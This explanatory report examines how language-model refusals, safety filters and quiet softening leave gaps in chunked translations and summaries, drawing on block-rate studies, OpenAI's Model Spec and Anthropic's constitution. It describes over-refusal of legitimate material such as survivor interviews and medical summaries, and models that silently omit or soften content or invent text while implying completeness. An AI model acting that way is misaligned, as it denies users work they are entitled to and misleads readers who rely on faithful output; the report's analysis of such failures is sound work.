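A third party who wants to suppress part of a document can plant text that triggers a refusal, and larger chunks let them suppress more of it.

Small chunks limit the loss but require more requests, each of which has to repeat the instructions. *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests* includes a log from a developer who was using Gemini to label accounting entries in chunks of up to 500. Google's filter against repeating existing sources, which isn't a safety filter, blocked one chunk three times. The software split it into halves of 250 entries, and one half failed three times. It split that half again, and both pieces of 125 failed three times each. The 12 blocked requests used about 424,000 input tokens and produced no labels.

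Each split added 11,784 tokens to the total, evidently the size of the instructions sent with every request. At 125 entries per chunk, those instructions made up half the prompt. Splitting also created a new way to lose text, because the two halves of the 250-entry chunk were numbered 0001 and 0002, which other chunks in the same job already used. If the software saved its results under those numbers, one chunk's labels could have overwritten another's.

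Chunk size also affects quality. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) identifies three sources of loss in long documents: splitting up content that belongs together, the model's confusion over long inputs, and joining the results badly. When confusion grows faster than input length and the chunks don't depend much on one another, a weaker model that works in chunks can outperform a stronger one that takes the whole text at once. Safety blocks add another loss, which grows with chunk size.

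The measurements mostly favour moderate chunks over whole documents. One test in *When Do Agents Help?* required a model to reproduce entire texts. A single request per document recovered 71.5% of the human editors' pairings, while chunks of about 850 words recovered 93.4%. Wang and colleagues had a small Qwen model translate talks in chunks of 256 to 512 tokens. Its score for overlap with human translations rose from 25.9 to 30.0 for translations out of English but barely changed for translations into English.

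Developers can make up for the lost context by sending more of the document with each chunk, but this can undo the protection of small chunks. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* tests a method that gives the model the whole source first, then asks for one segment at a time in the same conversation. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised an automatic quality score from 83.0 to 84.4 compared with translating each segment alone. But the entire source stays in the conversation, so an input filter triggered by one paragraph could block the request for every segment.

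## When the model itself leaves text out, and what developers ask of it

If the model skips a passage or makes it vague and then finishes normally, software that checks every stop reason will still miss the omission. How a model handles such a passage depends largely on its training, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for how their models should behave.

### From a refusal to a softer word

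Suppose the missing paragraph of the Turkish statement includes this sentence: "He called me a whore, held me against the wall and broke two of my fingers." The table shows four invented examples of replies from a model that avoids the content.

| What the model does | What the lawyer reads | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses in the middle of the translation | "I can't translate this part of the text." | The whole sentence, but she knows it exists |
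| Substitutes a vague paraphrase | "There was an incident between us." | The insult, the restraint and the injury |
| Softens the wording | "He insulted me, held me back and hurt my hand." | The sexual insult and the broken bones |
| Drops the detail from a summary | "The witness describes a dispute with a former colleague." | Any sign of violence |

The refusal does the least damage, because it shows the lawyer that the statement contains something she hasn't read. The softened version is the hardest to catch, because every clause of the source has a counterpart in it and a coverage check would find nothing missing. But "a hurt hand" could lead to a different criminal charge than "two broken fingers".

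Softening is also hard to tell apart from ordinary mistranslation. Many insults have no exact English equivalent, and a model that picks a milder word may just have misjudged the tone. A large sample might separate the two, because ordinary errors should make some insults weaker and others stronger, while a model that avoids offensive language would mostly make them weaker. But someone has to score the sample first, which Wuhrmann and colleagues' judge models couldn't do consistently.

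### Refusals and omissions in answers about politicians

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) measured both open refusal and quiet omission in answers to questions, not in translations or summaries. The researchers gave 14 models the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists and other political figures. They used whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported, and analysed 156,486 replies. The models came from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel, and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

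Noels and colleagues call an open refusal "hard censorship" and a selective omission "soft censorship". They use the word loosely, because they usually couldn't tell whether anyone had intended the refusal or omission.

About 3.3% of the replies, or roughly 5,200, were refusals. Some were error messages, and others were canned texts, which the researchers identified by finding the same wording in replies about different people. The model wrote the rest itself, and a second language model found these by comparing each reply with the person's Wikipedia page. Noels and colleagues assume that the error messages and canned texts come from filters outside the model, and that the refusals it wrote itself come from its training.

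Every model wrote some refusals itself. Only DeepSeek's model and the two versions of Gemini also returned errors, so software that counted errors would have missed every refusal from the other 11 models. The count of written refusals is approximate, because it includes a reply in which Gemini pointed out that two famous people were called Michael Collins.

The Gemini release that ran with its adjustable filters on, at the default settings, refused far more often than the release that ran with them off. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two models themselves.

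Omissions were harder to measure because there was no source text to compare the answers with, so the researchers compared the models' answers with each other. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recorded whether each description presented the person as having helped or harmed human rights, advanced or set back the UN's development goals, and committed or fought international crimes such as genocide. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned, for example, a particular crime, a model's omission of it counted as soft censorship.

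By this method, the models agreed in linking 310 people in one regional group, "other developed countries", to at least one crime. GPT-4o left out such a crime for 9% of them, or about 28 people. Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan tended to omit more. They also wrote shorter answers, and the study didn't control for length, so its results can't show whether the omissions were due to evasion or brevity. Some groups were also very small. The models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures, so a single omission would change a model's rate for that group by 11 percentage points.

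Models tended either to refuse or to omit, and few did both often. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures, but it often omitted information about them. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have judged it fairly open on Chinese politics.

These rates can't be carried over to translation or summarization, because a model may behave differently when it is given the text. DeepSeek's R1, for example, summarized and translated articles on subjects it wouldn't discuss freely. Translation is easier to check in one respect, because the source shows exactly what the output should contain.

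Summaries are closer to the answers in this study, since there is no fixed list of what a summary must include. Researchers could have ten models summarize the same ruling and look for facts that eight or more include. But this method can't detect an omission that most models share. If seven of the ten left out a rape, there would be no consensus to include it.

### OpenAI's rule for text the user supplies

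*SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their makers' published rules, contrasts Anthropic's "constitution" of behavioural principles, on which it trains Claude, with the detailed guidelines OpenAI maintains in its Model Spec.

OpenAI has had a rule on transformation tasks since the first version of its *Model Spec* (2024), in which it told its models never to refuse to transform or analyse content that the user had supplied. This exception took precedence over the rules against hazardous information, private data and sexual content, all listed in *Introducing the Model Spec*.

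OpenAI has since narrowed the exception. By February 2025 it no longer covered sexual content involving minors, according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI asks models to comply with "limited requests" to transform material the exception covers. The company has updated the document at least twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't list the transformation rule among the changes, but both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe.

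The October 2025 version limits three groups of content. Models may never produce prohibited content, which covers only sexual content involving minors. They may produce restricted content, such as dangerous instructions or sensitive personal data, only when transforming text the user supplied. They may produce sensitive content, such as erotica or gore, when transforming text and also in suitable contexts such as medicine, history or news.

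In one of OpenAI's examples of the rule, a user asks how to say "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" in German. The model should translate the question, and answering "I can't help with that" counts as a violation. In another example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should make the table, although it should refuse to look up a private person's number.

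OpenAI gives two reasons for the rule besides the fact that the user already has the text. Many simpler tools can translate, format or spell-check text, so a refusal by the model prevents little. People also have legitimate reasons to process sensitive material, such as moderating or labelling it.

By the same reasoning, the model may use only what is in the user's text. It may not add forbidden material, fill in missing parts, fix errors in instructions meant to cause harm, or fetch forbidden content from a link or title. The first row of the table below is OpenAI's example, and the other rows apply OpenAI's rules to invented cases.

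| What the user supplies | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A question about buying cannabis | Translate it |
| A scanned sabotage manual with one illegible step | Translate the rest without guessing the missing step |
| A rough transcript of a drug recipe with a wrong quantity | Correct the grammar but leave the quantity alone |
| A link to a page with a bomb recipe | Decline to fetch and translate the recipe |
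| A survivor's account of childhood abuse, without graphic detail | Translate it in a factual tone |
| The same account with graphic sexual detail | Refuse the graphic content |

A gap in a translation can be correct if the source has the same gap, as with the illegible step in the sabotage manual. A reader who can't see the scan can't tell that the gap is in the source unless the translation marks the step as illegible.

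The last two rows matter most for courts. OpenAI lets its models discuss sexual content involving minors in educational contexts, including non-graphic references to rape or abuse in personal accounts. If it applies this allowance to translations, an OpenAI model could translate the sentence about a fifteen-year-old girl reporting a sexual assault, which Gemini refused in Tekgürler's test. A judgment that describes the physical acts in detail would probably fall outside the allowance, but it may need that detail because the offence can depend on exactly what happened.

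The exception overrides only the rules on restricted and sensitive content, and OpenAI separately rules out any help with creating chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model would presumably have to refuse to translate a working recipe for nerve gas, even though the exception lets it translate other dangerous instructions, which count as "restricted" content.

### Rules against quiet changes

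Several other rules in OpenAI's Model Spec bear on softening and skipping text. One tells the model not to change anything in a transformation task that the user didn't ask it to change. In the example given, a developer asks the model to add type labels to code that contains a bug and to return only the code. The correct reply adds the labels and leaves the bug in place. By the same logic, a translated insult should be as insulting as the original.

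Shortening a long job without permission is also a violation. When a user asks for changes to a file that is too long for one reply, the model should do the first part, explain the limit and offer to continue, rather than process some portions and abbreviate the rest. In another example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. A reply that gives kilometres without mentioning the restriction is accurate, but OpenAI classes it as misleading.

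These rules can conflict with a common instruction in translation software. Developers often ask for "just the translation" so that their program can paste the reply into a document, and OpenAI tells the model to follow such instructions without comment. If the model has to decline a passage, a note about it would break the requested format. OpenAI addresses a similar conflict elsewhere in its rules, where it tells the model what to do when it can't follow a format without breaking a more important rule. The model should refuse in whatever way the format provides, or else break the format and refuse in plain text.

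In the lawyer's case, this means the model should write its refusal into the English text even though the software requested only a translation. Some developers will see that as a bug, but it would serve the lawyer better than a file with a paragraph missing and no notice of the gap.

OpenAI's preferred style of refusal may make softening more likely. In September 2025 the company adopted "safe completion" in the Model Spec, according to its release notes. Under this approach, the model briefly explains why it can't answer fully and then provides as much acceptable content as it can. If a user asks for an explicit story about sex on a train, for instance, the model should say that it can't write explicit material and then write a milder version.

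A safe completion works well in a conversation, where the user reads the model's explanation first. In a translation, it could be a toned-down paragraph with a sentence of explanation above it. If the software strips the explanation as unwanted commentary, the safe completion becomes a silent omission, because the reader gets the softened text with no warning even though the model disclosed the change.

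OpenAI's strictest disclosure rule covers omissions that local law requires beyond the Model Spec's own limits. In these cases, the model must state in every response what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the information itself. For ordinary refusals, the model should only "typically" explain itself. A reader of a translation needs the notice equally in both cases.

Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should be open about declining. Anthropic regards it as dishonest for Claude to deliver a watered-down result while implying that it is its best effort. Whatever the developer's instructions, Claude should also tell users what it won't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere.

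Anthropic's rule applies to the softened translation in the first table. Claude would break it by knowingly writing "hurt my hand" for two broken fingers and presenting the result as a translation. Claude could comply by translating the sentence in full or by openly declining to translate it. In a translation program, however, the "user" that receives Claude's notice is often software.

### A filter can block what the model should translate

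OpenAI's transformation rule applies only to the model. OpenAI reserves the right to add precautions around the model, such as blocking specific requests and watching for unusual activity, because, it says, the model often lacks the context to judge misuse by itself. It places these precautions outside the scope of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states more generally that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies.

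A security firm could therefore ask OpenAI's service to translate a malware report, which the model is supposed to do, and a filter could stop the request. Neither the model nor the filter would have broken a published rule. OpenAI hopes the Model Spec will help people tell whether a behaviour is a "bug or a feature", but it can't settle that question when a filter causes the gap.

The separation makes some sense. A filter can respond to a pattern across hundreds of requests, while the model receives only one of them. A single paragraph about a software flaw looks harmless, but a stream of requests from one account might add up to an attack. The drawback is that developers can't predict from the transformation rule which passages will come back.

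OpenAI's models don't always follow the rule either. OpenAI writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of its current models. It also acknowledges that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour or fail to cover unusual situations. A model can also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. For example, a model trained mostly on short translation requests might follow the rule on those but skip a violent paragraph in a long witness statement.

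To track such gaps, OpenAI has released a set of tests meant to measure how well models follow the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The tests cover as many of its rules as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI reports that its newer models comply better than its older ones, but it attributes a small part of the improvement to judging the older models by rules written after their release.

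A few examples per rule can show whether a model has broadly learned the rule, but they are too few to measure how often it fails in a long document, where even a low failure rate matters. If a model handles 99.5% of sensitive passages correctly and its failures are independent, there is a 71% chance that it mishandles at least one passage in a collection of testimony that contains 250 of them.

### Whether a silent gap is a lie

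OpenAI defines lying by omission as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The missing account of the assault is clearly material, because the lawyer now believes that her witness never described an attack. It is harder to establish whether the model withheld it deliberately.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may in some cases provide evidence that an omission was deliberate. For example, a model might write that a passage is too violent and that it will summarize it instead. In other cases, training may only have made certain words less likely, so the model writes "incident" instead of "assault" without anything resembling a decision. Noels and colleagues faced the same difficulty and measured omissions without trying to determine intent. That approach also works for translation, because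 an output can mislead its reader whether or not the omission was deliberate.

A translation implies that it contains everything in the source, so a single missing paragraph misleads the reader. A summary implies only that it includes what matters most. A summary of a statement describing an attack can omit the colour of the front door, but omitting the attack would mislead the reader about what the statement contains. Readers don't expect a reply to "Tell me about Stalin" to contain everything known about him, so only a glaring omission there would deceive them.

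Under OpenAI's rules, a developer can override the honesty rule only with an explicit instruction. A request for "just the translation" is therefore a weak justification for not mentioning a gap. It is an instruction about format, and a developer who writes it is unlikely to mean that the model should hide missing passages.

OpenAI allows a lie of omission in one situation. If a user lists chemicals and steps to find out whether they would make a weapon, a refusal would confirm the guess, so the model may answer as if it didn't know. Even then, OpenAI prefers a refusal to a lie of omission. This exception doesn't justify silent gaps in a translation, because the user already has the source and an open refusal reveals only that the model won't translate a certain paragraph.

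Unlike a model that leaves text out, a filter does not itself mislead the reader, because it produces no text for the reader. The developer's software creates the false impression later, when it presents the remaining passages as the whole document. The developer is being deceptive if they know that passages go missing and still advertise complete translations, and careless if they never checked.

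A model that merges partial summaries also can't disclose that one is missing if nothing marks the gap. Rules on honest refusal therefore can't prevent gaps that arise outside the model, however well the model follows them.

### Refusing some passages or translating everything

The main argument for translating everything, which OpenAI itself makes, is that refusing prevents little harm. Refusing also hurts people with good reasons to read the material, such as lawyers, historians and moderators. A model that processes one chunk at a time also has little evidence of why someone wants the text translated.

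The argument is weakest where the translation itself gives the user something new. A good translation would give usable instructions to a person who has a bomb-making manual in a language they can't read. OpenAI's answer, that simpler tools can translate too, is convincing for a tourist's question about cannabis but less so for a long technical manual, where one mistranslated quantity could make the instructions useless and a more accurate translator is therefore more dangerous.

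Sexual content involving minors raises a different objection, because every translation is a new piece of abusive material, regardless of what the reader learns from it. This can justify a ban even when the user already has the original. But a ban also burdens the courts and child protection agencies that have to read such texts to prosecute the people who made them.

Neither objection applies to most of the passages discussed here. Insults, threats and descriptions of beatings give the reader no new ability to hurt anyone, so there is a strong case for translating them in full. A much smaller group of texts, mainly working instructions for serious weapons and sexual depictions of children, gives a model good reason to refuse.

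Even for that smaller group, there is no reason to leave the passage out silently. An open refusal withholds the same content and lets a court send the one missing paragraph to a sworn translator.

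## How often passages are blocked, and which ones

Researchers have measured block rates from zero to 97.5% of requests. The rate depends mainly on the text and the model. Ordinary sentences rarely set off a filter or a refusal, but accounts of war, shootings and sexual assault often do. Two models from the same company can treat the same text very differently.

### A memoir with nearly a quarter of its sentences missing

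The most detailed count of blocked passages in one long document comes from Tekgürler's 2025 test of the Ottoman prisoner's memoir. The prisoner, Osman Agha, was held in Austria for 11 years in the late seventeenth century and wrote about battles, beatings and love affairs. Tekgürler sent the text to Gemini 1.5 Pro one sentence at a time, using code adapted from Google's translation example.

After one pass, 208 of the 755 sentences had no translation. Models sometimes fail for no clear reason, so Tekgürler sent those sentences again, and Gemini translated 34 of them. The other 174, or 23% of the total, still had no translation.

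Tekgürler also ran the test on a German translation of the memoir, to find out whether Gemini had trouble because Ottoman Turkish is so rare in digital form. After two passes, about 19% of the 1,699 German sentences had no translation. The two rates are close enough to suggest that the story itself set off the filter. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 14% to 23%, but nothing in its results matches the 14%.)

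Gemini's filter scored each sentence for four kinds of harm and could block it for more than one. The table counts a sentence under every category that applied, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Category | Ottoman text (174 blocked sentences) | German text (327 blocked sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 130 (75%) | 184 (56%) |
| Hate speech | 58 (33%) | 74 (23%) |
| Sexually explicit | 50 (29%) | 138 (42%) |
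| Dangerous content | 41 (24%) | 79 (24%) |

Tekgürler considers the two patterns broadly similar, though sexual content accounts for a clearly larger share of the German blocks. The harassment label is surprising for a 300-year-old memoir, but the filter may have treated threats and insults between people in the story as the writer's own.

Tekgürler divided the text into groups of 25 sentences and found that the flags on blocked passages varied with the plot. The combination of hate speech, dangerous content and harassment was most common near the beginning, when Osman is captured, and near the end, when he escapes across Austria in disguise. Flags for sexual content clustered in passages about his relationship with a widowed noblewoman. Flags for harassment, alone or with hate speech, appeared throughout.

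Some blocks were plain mistakes. The sentence about the blacksmith's workshop, which the filter apparently misread as a brothel, was the only one in the Ottoman text flagged in all four categories. In another sentence, Osman accuses a man of violating a young woman who now fears she is pregnant. The filter rated the sentence as highly severe sexual content (0.867), but Tekgürler objects that an account of sexual assault is not sexually explicit material.

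The filter could also block a passage that it gave low severity scores. One blocked sentence describes Austrian officers shooting some of their own soldiers to stop them from murdering Muslims. Its severity scores were 0.282 for harassment and 0.357 for hate speech, but the filter's confidence in both labels was above 60%.

One sentence stayed blocked even with the adjustable filters off. It describes a sexual encounter with a fifteen-year-old girl, so it was probably blocked by a child-safety protection that users can't turn off. That protection is easier to defend here than in the case of Tekgürler's test sentence about a reported assault.

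Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old. The adjustable filters are now off by default, so a current Gemini model would probably translate most of these sentences, but nobody seems to have repeated the test.

### Ordinary sentences

A memoir of war and captivity is an extreme case. *MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary text. Two models from March 2024, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2, translated 997 general sentences in all 20 directions between Czech, English, Polish, Slovak and Slovene, for a total of 19,940 translations per model. GPT-3.5 returned 109 empty replies (0.55%) and PaLM-2 returned 23 (0.12%).

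Kot and colleagues checked every empty reply by hand. The source sentences all involved subjects such as racial stereotyping, sex, manslaughter, drugs or explosives. Google Translate, a conventional translation system, skipped none of these sentences and scored about as well as the two language models on translation quality.

Whether a sentence was translated also depended on the target language. GPT-3.5 or PaLM-2 (the paper doesn't specify which) translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" from English into Polish, but the same sentence triggered the filter when the target language was Czech. Since the English was identical, the filter was probably reacting to the Czech output.

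*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested translation of medical and crisis-related texts, and OpenAI's filters blocked some output from GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filters worked badly in certain languages or the models had mistranslated harmless text into actual hate speech. They saw no such blocks with Claude or Gemini.

Language also affects how models answer sensitive questions. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,118 such questions in 13 languages. Evasive or partial answers made up 14.3% of replies in German and 24.9% in Zulu. The study didn't test translation, so these percentages aren't rates of omission in translated text, but speakers of less common languages may well lose more text in translation too.

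### Encyclopedia pages and news

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages word for word every two weeks between July and September 2025. As in translation, the output should contain everything in the source. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. DeepSeek's chat model refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

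The figure for GPT-4.1 overstates its safety refusals, because about 70% of the refusals it counts cited page length. Without those, its rate would be about 1.2%, the same as GPT-5's. But length isn't always a believable reason. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing both its length and its sensitivity, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

Refusal rates also vary widely by subject, which averages don't show. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics that are heavily censored in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. This seems to conflict with the lack of censorship reported in *R1dacted*, but *R1dacted* tested a different DeepSeek model. Many of the refusals that Dai and colleagues recorded were error codes from DeepSeek's service, so a filter outside the model could also explain the conflict.

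Refusals changed from week to week without announcement. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%. Each topic had about ten pages at most, so both jumps involve few pages, and the abortion figure came from only two.

To test whether chance explained their results, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 some of the pages another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the control page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in any earlier round. A passage that is translated in one test may therefore still be refused the next time.

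These rates cover only explicit refusals, so the share of incomplete copies was higher. Dai and colleagues did not count replies that summarized the page, left out parts of it, or stopped partway and asked whether to go on. They also did not count cases where DeepSeek was asked to repeat a text about Taiwan and instead wrote a different one that followed the Chinese government's position.

The evidence on news consists of observations without counts, so it can't support a refusal rate. The GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* describes trials by an organization that monitors news around the world. Language models routinely refused to translate mainstream articles on the grounds that the story went against their company's values. The GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, a follow-up a day later, lists the subjects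 that models refused far more often than others, including Islam, indigenous peoples, women's issues and discrimination. Neither post names the models or gives a date, though the examples suggest that Joe Biden was president at the time. The pattern fits the confusion between use and mention, because an article about discrimination has to describe it.

### Newer models

The lowest nonzero block rate for translation in any large 2026 test comes from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). The model's safety filter blocked 10 of 17,495 attempts (about 0.06%) to rewrite sentences from African American English into standard American English. Most of the ten involved sexual content about minors or violent insults.

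Criminal rulings are a much harder test. Wuhrmann and colleagues collected 648 passages containing obscene, sexual or violent words from Swiss rulings and kept the 100 most severe. Sexual content or minors were the subject of 89, and physical violence was the subject of 11. The researchers sent each of five open models 15,600 requests to translate or summarize these 100 passages.

| Model | Translations refused | Summaries refused |
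|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% |

Wuhrmann and colleagues warn against applying these rates to routine court work, because most rulings contain no comparable passages. Three of the five models refused almost nothing, even among the worst passages the researchers could find, so the choice of model can matter more than the subject.

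Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German. Both Llama and GPT-OSS also refused more often when the instruction was in the source language than when it was in the target language.

GPT-OSS also refuses some harmless material. *CAT-Translate* (2026) used it to produce training data for a Japanese–English translation model and reports that GPT-OSS occasionally refused to translate texts, often summaries of medical research papers. The paper gives no refusal rate.

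In summaries, silent omission may be more common than refusal. A judge model marked 12.3% of Llama's summaries in the Swiss test as leaving out or softening sensitive details, compared with 0.2% of its translations. The figure for summaries is rough because the judge models were inconsistent, but the researchers read some of the summaries themselves and found that Llama sometimes omitted crucial details of the offence.

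Zhu and colleagues report the highest refusal rate for work on real documents. They used models to list themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence, and the models refused 44% of requests on average. Up to 65% of some men's accounts went unanalysed. The most common stated reason was that the descriptions of shootings were too graphic. A racial slur that the men used without hostility almost always led to a refusal. The models also often refused passages about race and sexual activity, two of the subjects the interviews were meant to explore. The refusal rate had almost no correlation with the study's quality scores, so readers could not tell from the scores how much was missing.

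Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in that study, refused far less often on other material. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), it refused at most 3% of requests to translate social media posts, and some of those refusals involved posts that were too short to translate. The tasks differ, but the contrast shows that a single refusal rate is a poor measure of how often a model refuses in general.

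Two tests of newer Gemini models, which asked for labels or scores rather than translations, found block rates in between. In *CRADLE Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked 14 of 600 texts about mental health crises (2.3%). Google's fixed "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" filter caught all 14, so turning off the adjustable filters wouldn't have helped. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Gemini refused to score about 1.1% of the material. Where the researchers could assign a block to a category, the rate was about 4.8% for nudity but zero or nearly zero for gambling, alcohol and dangerous challenges. The audit therefore undercounts the harmful content it was meant to measure.

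The share of passages blocked can change sharply from one version of a model to the next. *EnigmaForge* (2026) gave models 600 puzzles hidden in stories. Filters blocked 206 of them for Claude Fable 5 and 585 for its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, but none for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 or for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 did well on the 14 puzzles it received, so ability wasn't the problem. Because the test used puzzles rather than documents, the 97.5% block rate doesn't mean that Fable 5.1 would drop most of a translation. But a developer who relied on the rate measured for Fable 5 would have badly underestimated the rate for Fable 5.1.

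### Recordings and historical pages

There appears to be no published safety-block rate for transcribing recordings. The rates above are the closest guide for transcripts that a language model corrects afterwards.

Models may refuse to transcribe scans of historical documents for reasons unrelated to safety. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) tested models on handwritten Latin court records. As of December 2025, GPT-5.1 wouldn't attempt the longer cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't attempt any. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 for just the first few lines, it invented a text unrelated to the manuscript. It evidently couldn't read the handwriting, so its refusals were less misleading than its attempt. Counting all of these refusals as safety blocks would make the block rate far too high.

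Tekgürler's memoir is also a historical source, but scholars had already transcribed it, so its block rate covers only translation. That rate can't show how often a filter would stop a model from reading the original pages.

### The chance of at least one gap

Even a low rate adds up over a long document. Suppose a filter blocks a share *p* of all segments, and that what happens to one segment has no effect on the others. One segment gets through with a probability of 1 − *p*. Two segments both get through with a probability of (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *n* segments all get through with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one gap is whatever remains:

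1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to three of the rates measured for translation.

| Block rate per sentence | 100 sentences | 500 sentences | 2,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.057% (African American English test) | 6% | 25% | 68% |
| 0.12% (PaLM-2) | 11% | 45% | 91% |
| 0.55% (GPT-3.5) | 42% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

A document is more likely than not to have a gap once it reaches about 126 sentences at GPT-3.5's rate, or 578 at PaLM-2's.

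Potash's guessing game shows the same effect with 2026 models. Moonshot's filter flagged three of 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs, or 0.29%. By the formula, a set of 16 paragraphs has about a 5% chance of containing at least one flagged paragraph, and a set of 512 has a 78% chance. Moonshot rejected the sets of 512 and 1,024 paragraphs, while smaller sets passed.

### Why blocks come in groups

The formula assumes that blocks are independent, but the evidence suggests they aren't. If chance had decided which sentences Gemini translated, a second attempt at the memoir's 208 missing Ottoman sentences should have recovered about 150, but it recovered 34. The filter mostly blocked the same sentences again because their content hadn't changed.

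Refusals by the model itself vary more. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent every request three times. Of the requests that led to a refusal or a content warning at least once, fewer than a third did so all three times.

The MultiSlav rates have the same weakness. Each sentence went through 20 translation directions, so GPT-3.5's 109 empty replies could have come from as few as six sentences. A document without such sentences might have no gaps.

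Documents differ a lot, and whenever their block rates differ, putting the average rate into the formula overstates how many documents have gaps and doesn't show which ones they are. Suppose half the documents in an archive are harmless and lose nothing, while the other half lose 1.1% of their sentences. The average is 0.55%, and for a document of 500 sentences the formula gives a 94% chance of a gap. But almost every document in the second half has a gap and none in the first half does, so the actual chance for a document picked at random is about 50%.

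Blocks also cluster within a document, as they did around the episodes of Osman's life. Suppose sentences come in groups of five about the same event, and the filter blocks either the whole group or none of it. A document of 500 sentences then behaves like 100 independent units. At GPT-3.5's rate, the chance of at least one gap falls from 94% to 42%, but each gap is five sentences long, enough to remove a whole event.

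The German version of the memoir has about twice as many sentences as the Ottoman one, so each Ottoman sentence covers about as much of the story as two German sentences. The filter blocked 19% of the German sentences. If those blocks were independent of each other, it should have blocked about 35% of the Ottoman sentences. It blocked 23%, as one would expect if sentences that trigger the filter tend to be next to each other. This is only a rough check, because the languages differ and the two sets don't cover exactly the same passages.

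If 0.55% of sentences are lost, documents of 500 sentences lose an average of 2.75 each, whether the losses are spread evenly or concentrated in a few files. The average is therefore useful for estimating how much of an archive is missing, but not for judging a particular document.

A rate measured on general sentences would be misleading for the lawyer's Turkish statement. If the filter blocked 0.12% of ordinary chunks, there would be a 4.6% chance of a gap somewhere in the 39 chunks that don't describe the assault. If it blocked accounts of assault as often as GPT-OSS refused to translate the severe Swiss passages, the one chunk that does describe it would have a 7% chance by itself. The lawyer would learn more from a test on 50 similar statements than from any published average.

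## Finding missing passages by machine

Software can look for missing passages by reading the stop reason in each reply, counting what came back, matching the output to the source sentence by sentence, or asking a language model to compare the two. Reading stop reasons and counting take almost no computing, and they catch large gaps. Finding a single lost sentence usually requires comparing both texts, and even that often misses a fact left out of a summary.

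### Stop reasons

A check on stop reasons needs only the service's reply. Yu's translation system accepts a chunk only if the reply ended normally and contains text, so a reply that hit the length limit fails. If the stop reason is a content filter, the system discards the attempt and sends the chunk to a separate route for blocked text.

False alarms should be rare, because the service itself reports the block. But the check depends on the service recording the stop reason correctly, and Yu lists missing or inaccurate stop reasons as a remaining risk. The check also misses anything the model leaves out of a response that ends normally.

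A stop reason applies to a whole request, so smaller requests locate an omission more precisely. Tekgürler sent the Ottoman memoir one sentence at a time, so each empty reply identified one missing sentence. If a request contains 30 paragraphs, the stop reason shows only that something in them triggered the filter.

### Numbered segments and paragraph counts

Counting can also catch text that the model silently dropped. In the strictest version, the software numbers every paragraph of the source and tells the model to return each number with its translation. If the software sends paragraphs 1 to 30 and number 17 doesn't come back, paragraph 17 is probably missing. The check works in any language and shows where the gap is.

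Counting numbered paragraphs gives a false alarm when the model merges two paragraphs under one number or drops the numbers. It also misses partial omissions, because a model can return number 17 followed by a vague paraphrase or half the paragraph, and the count will still be right.

Yu's check, added after the incident in which 29 paragraphs disappeared, is much looser. It rejects a chunk only if the output has both fewer than 70% as many paragraphs as the source and fewer than 15% as many characters.

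The table shows this calculation for a chunk of 30 equally long paragraphs, assuming that a complete translation has as many characters as the source.

| Paragraphs returned | Paragraph retention | Character ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 30 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Rejected |
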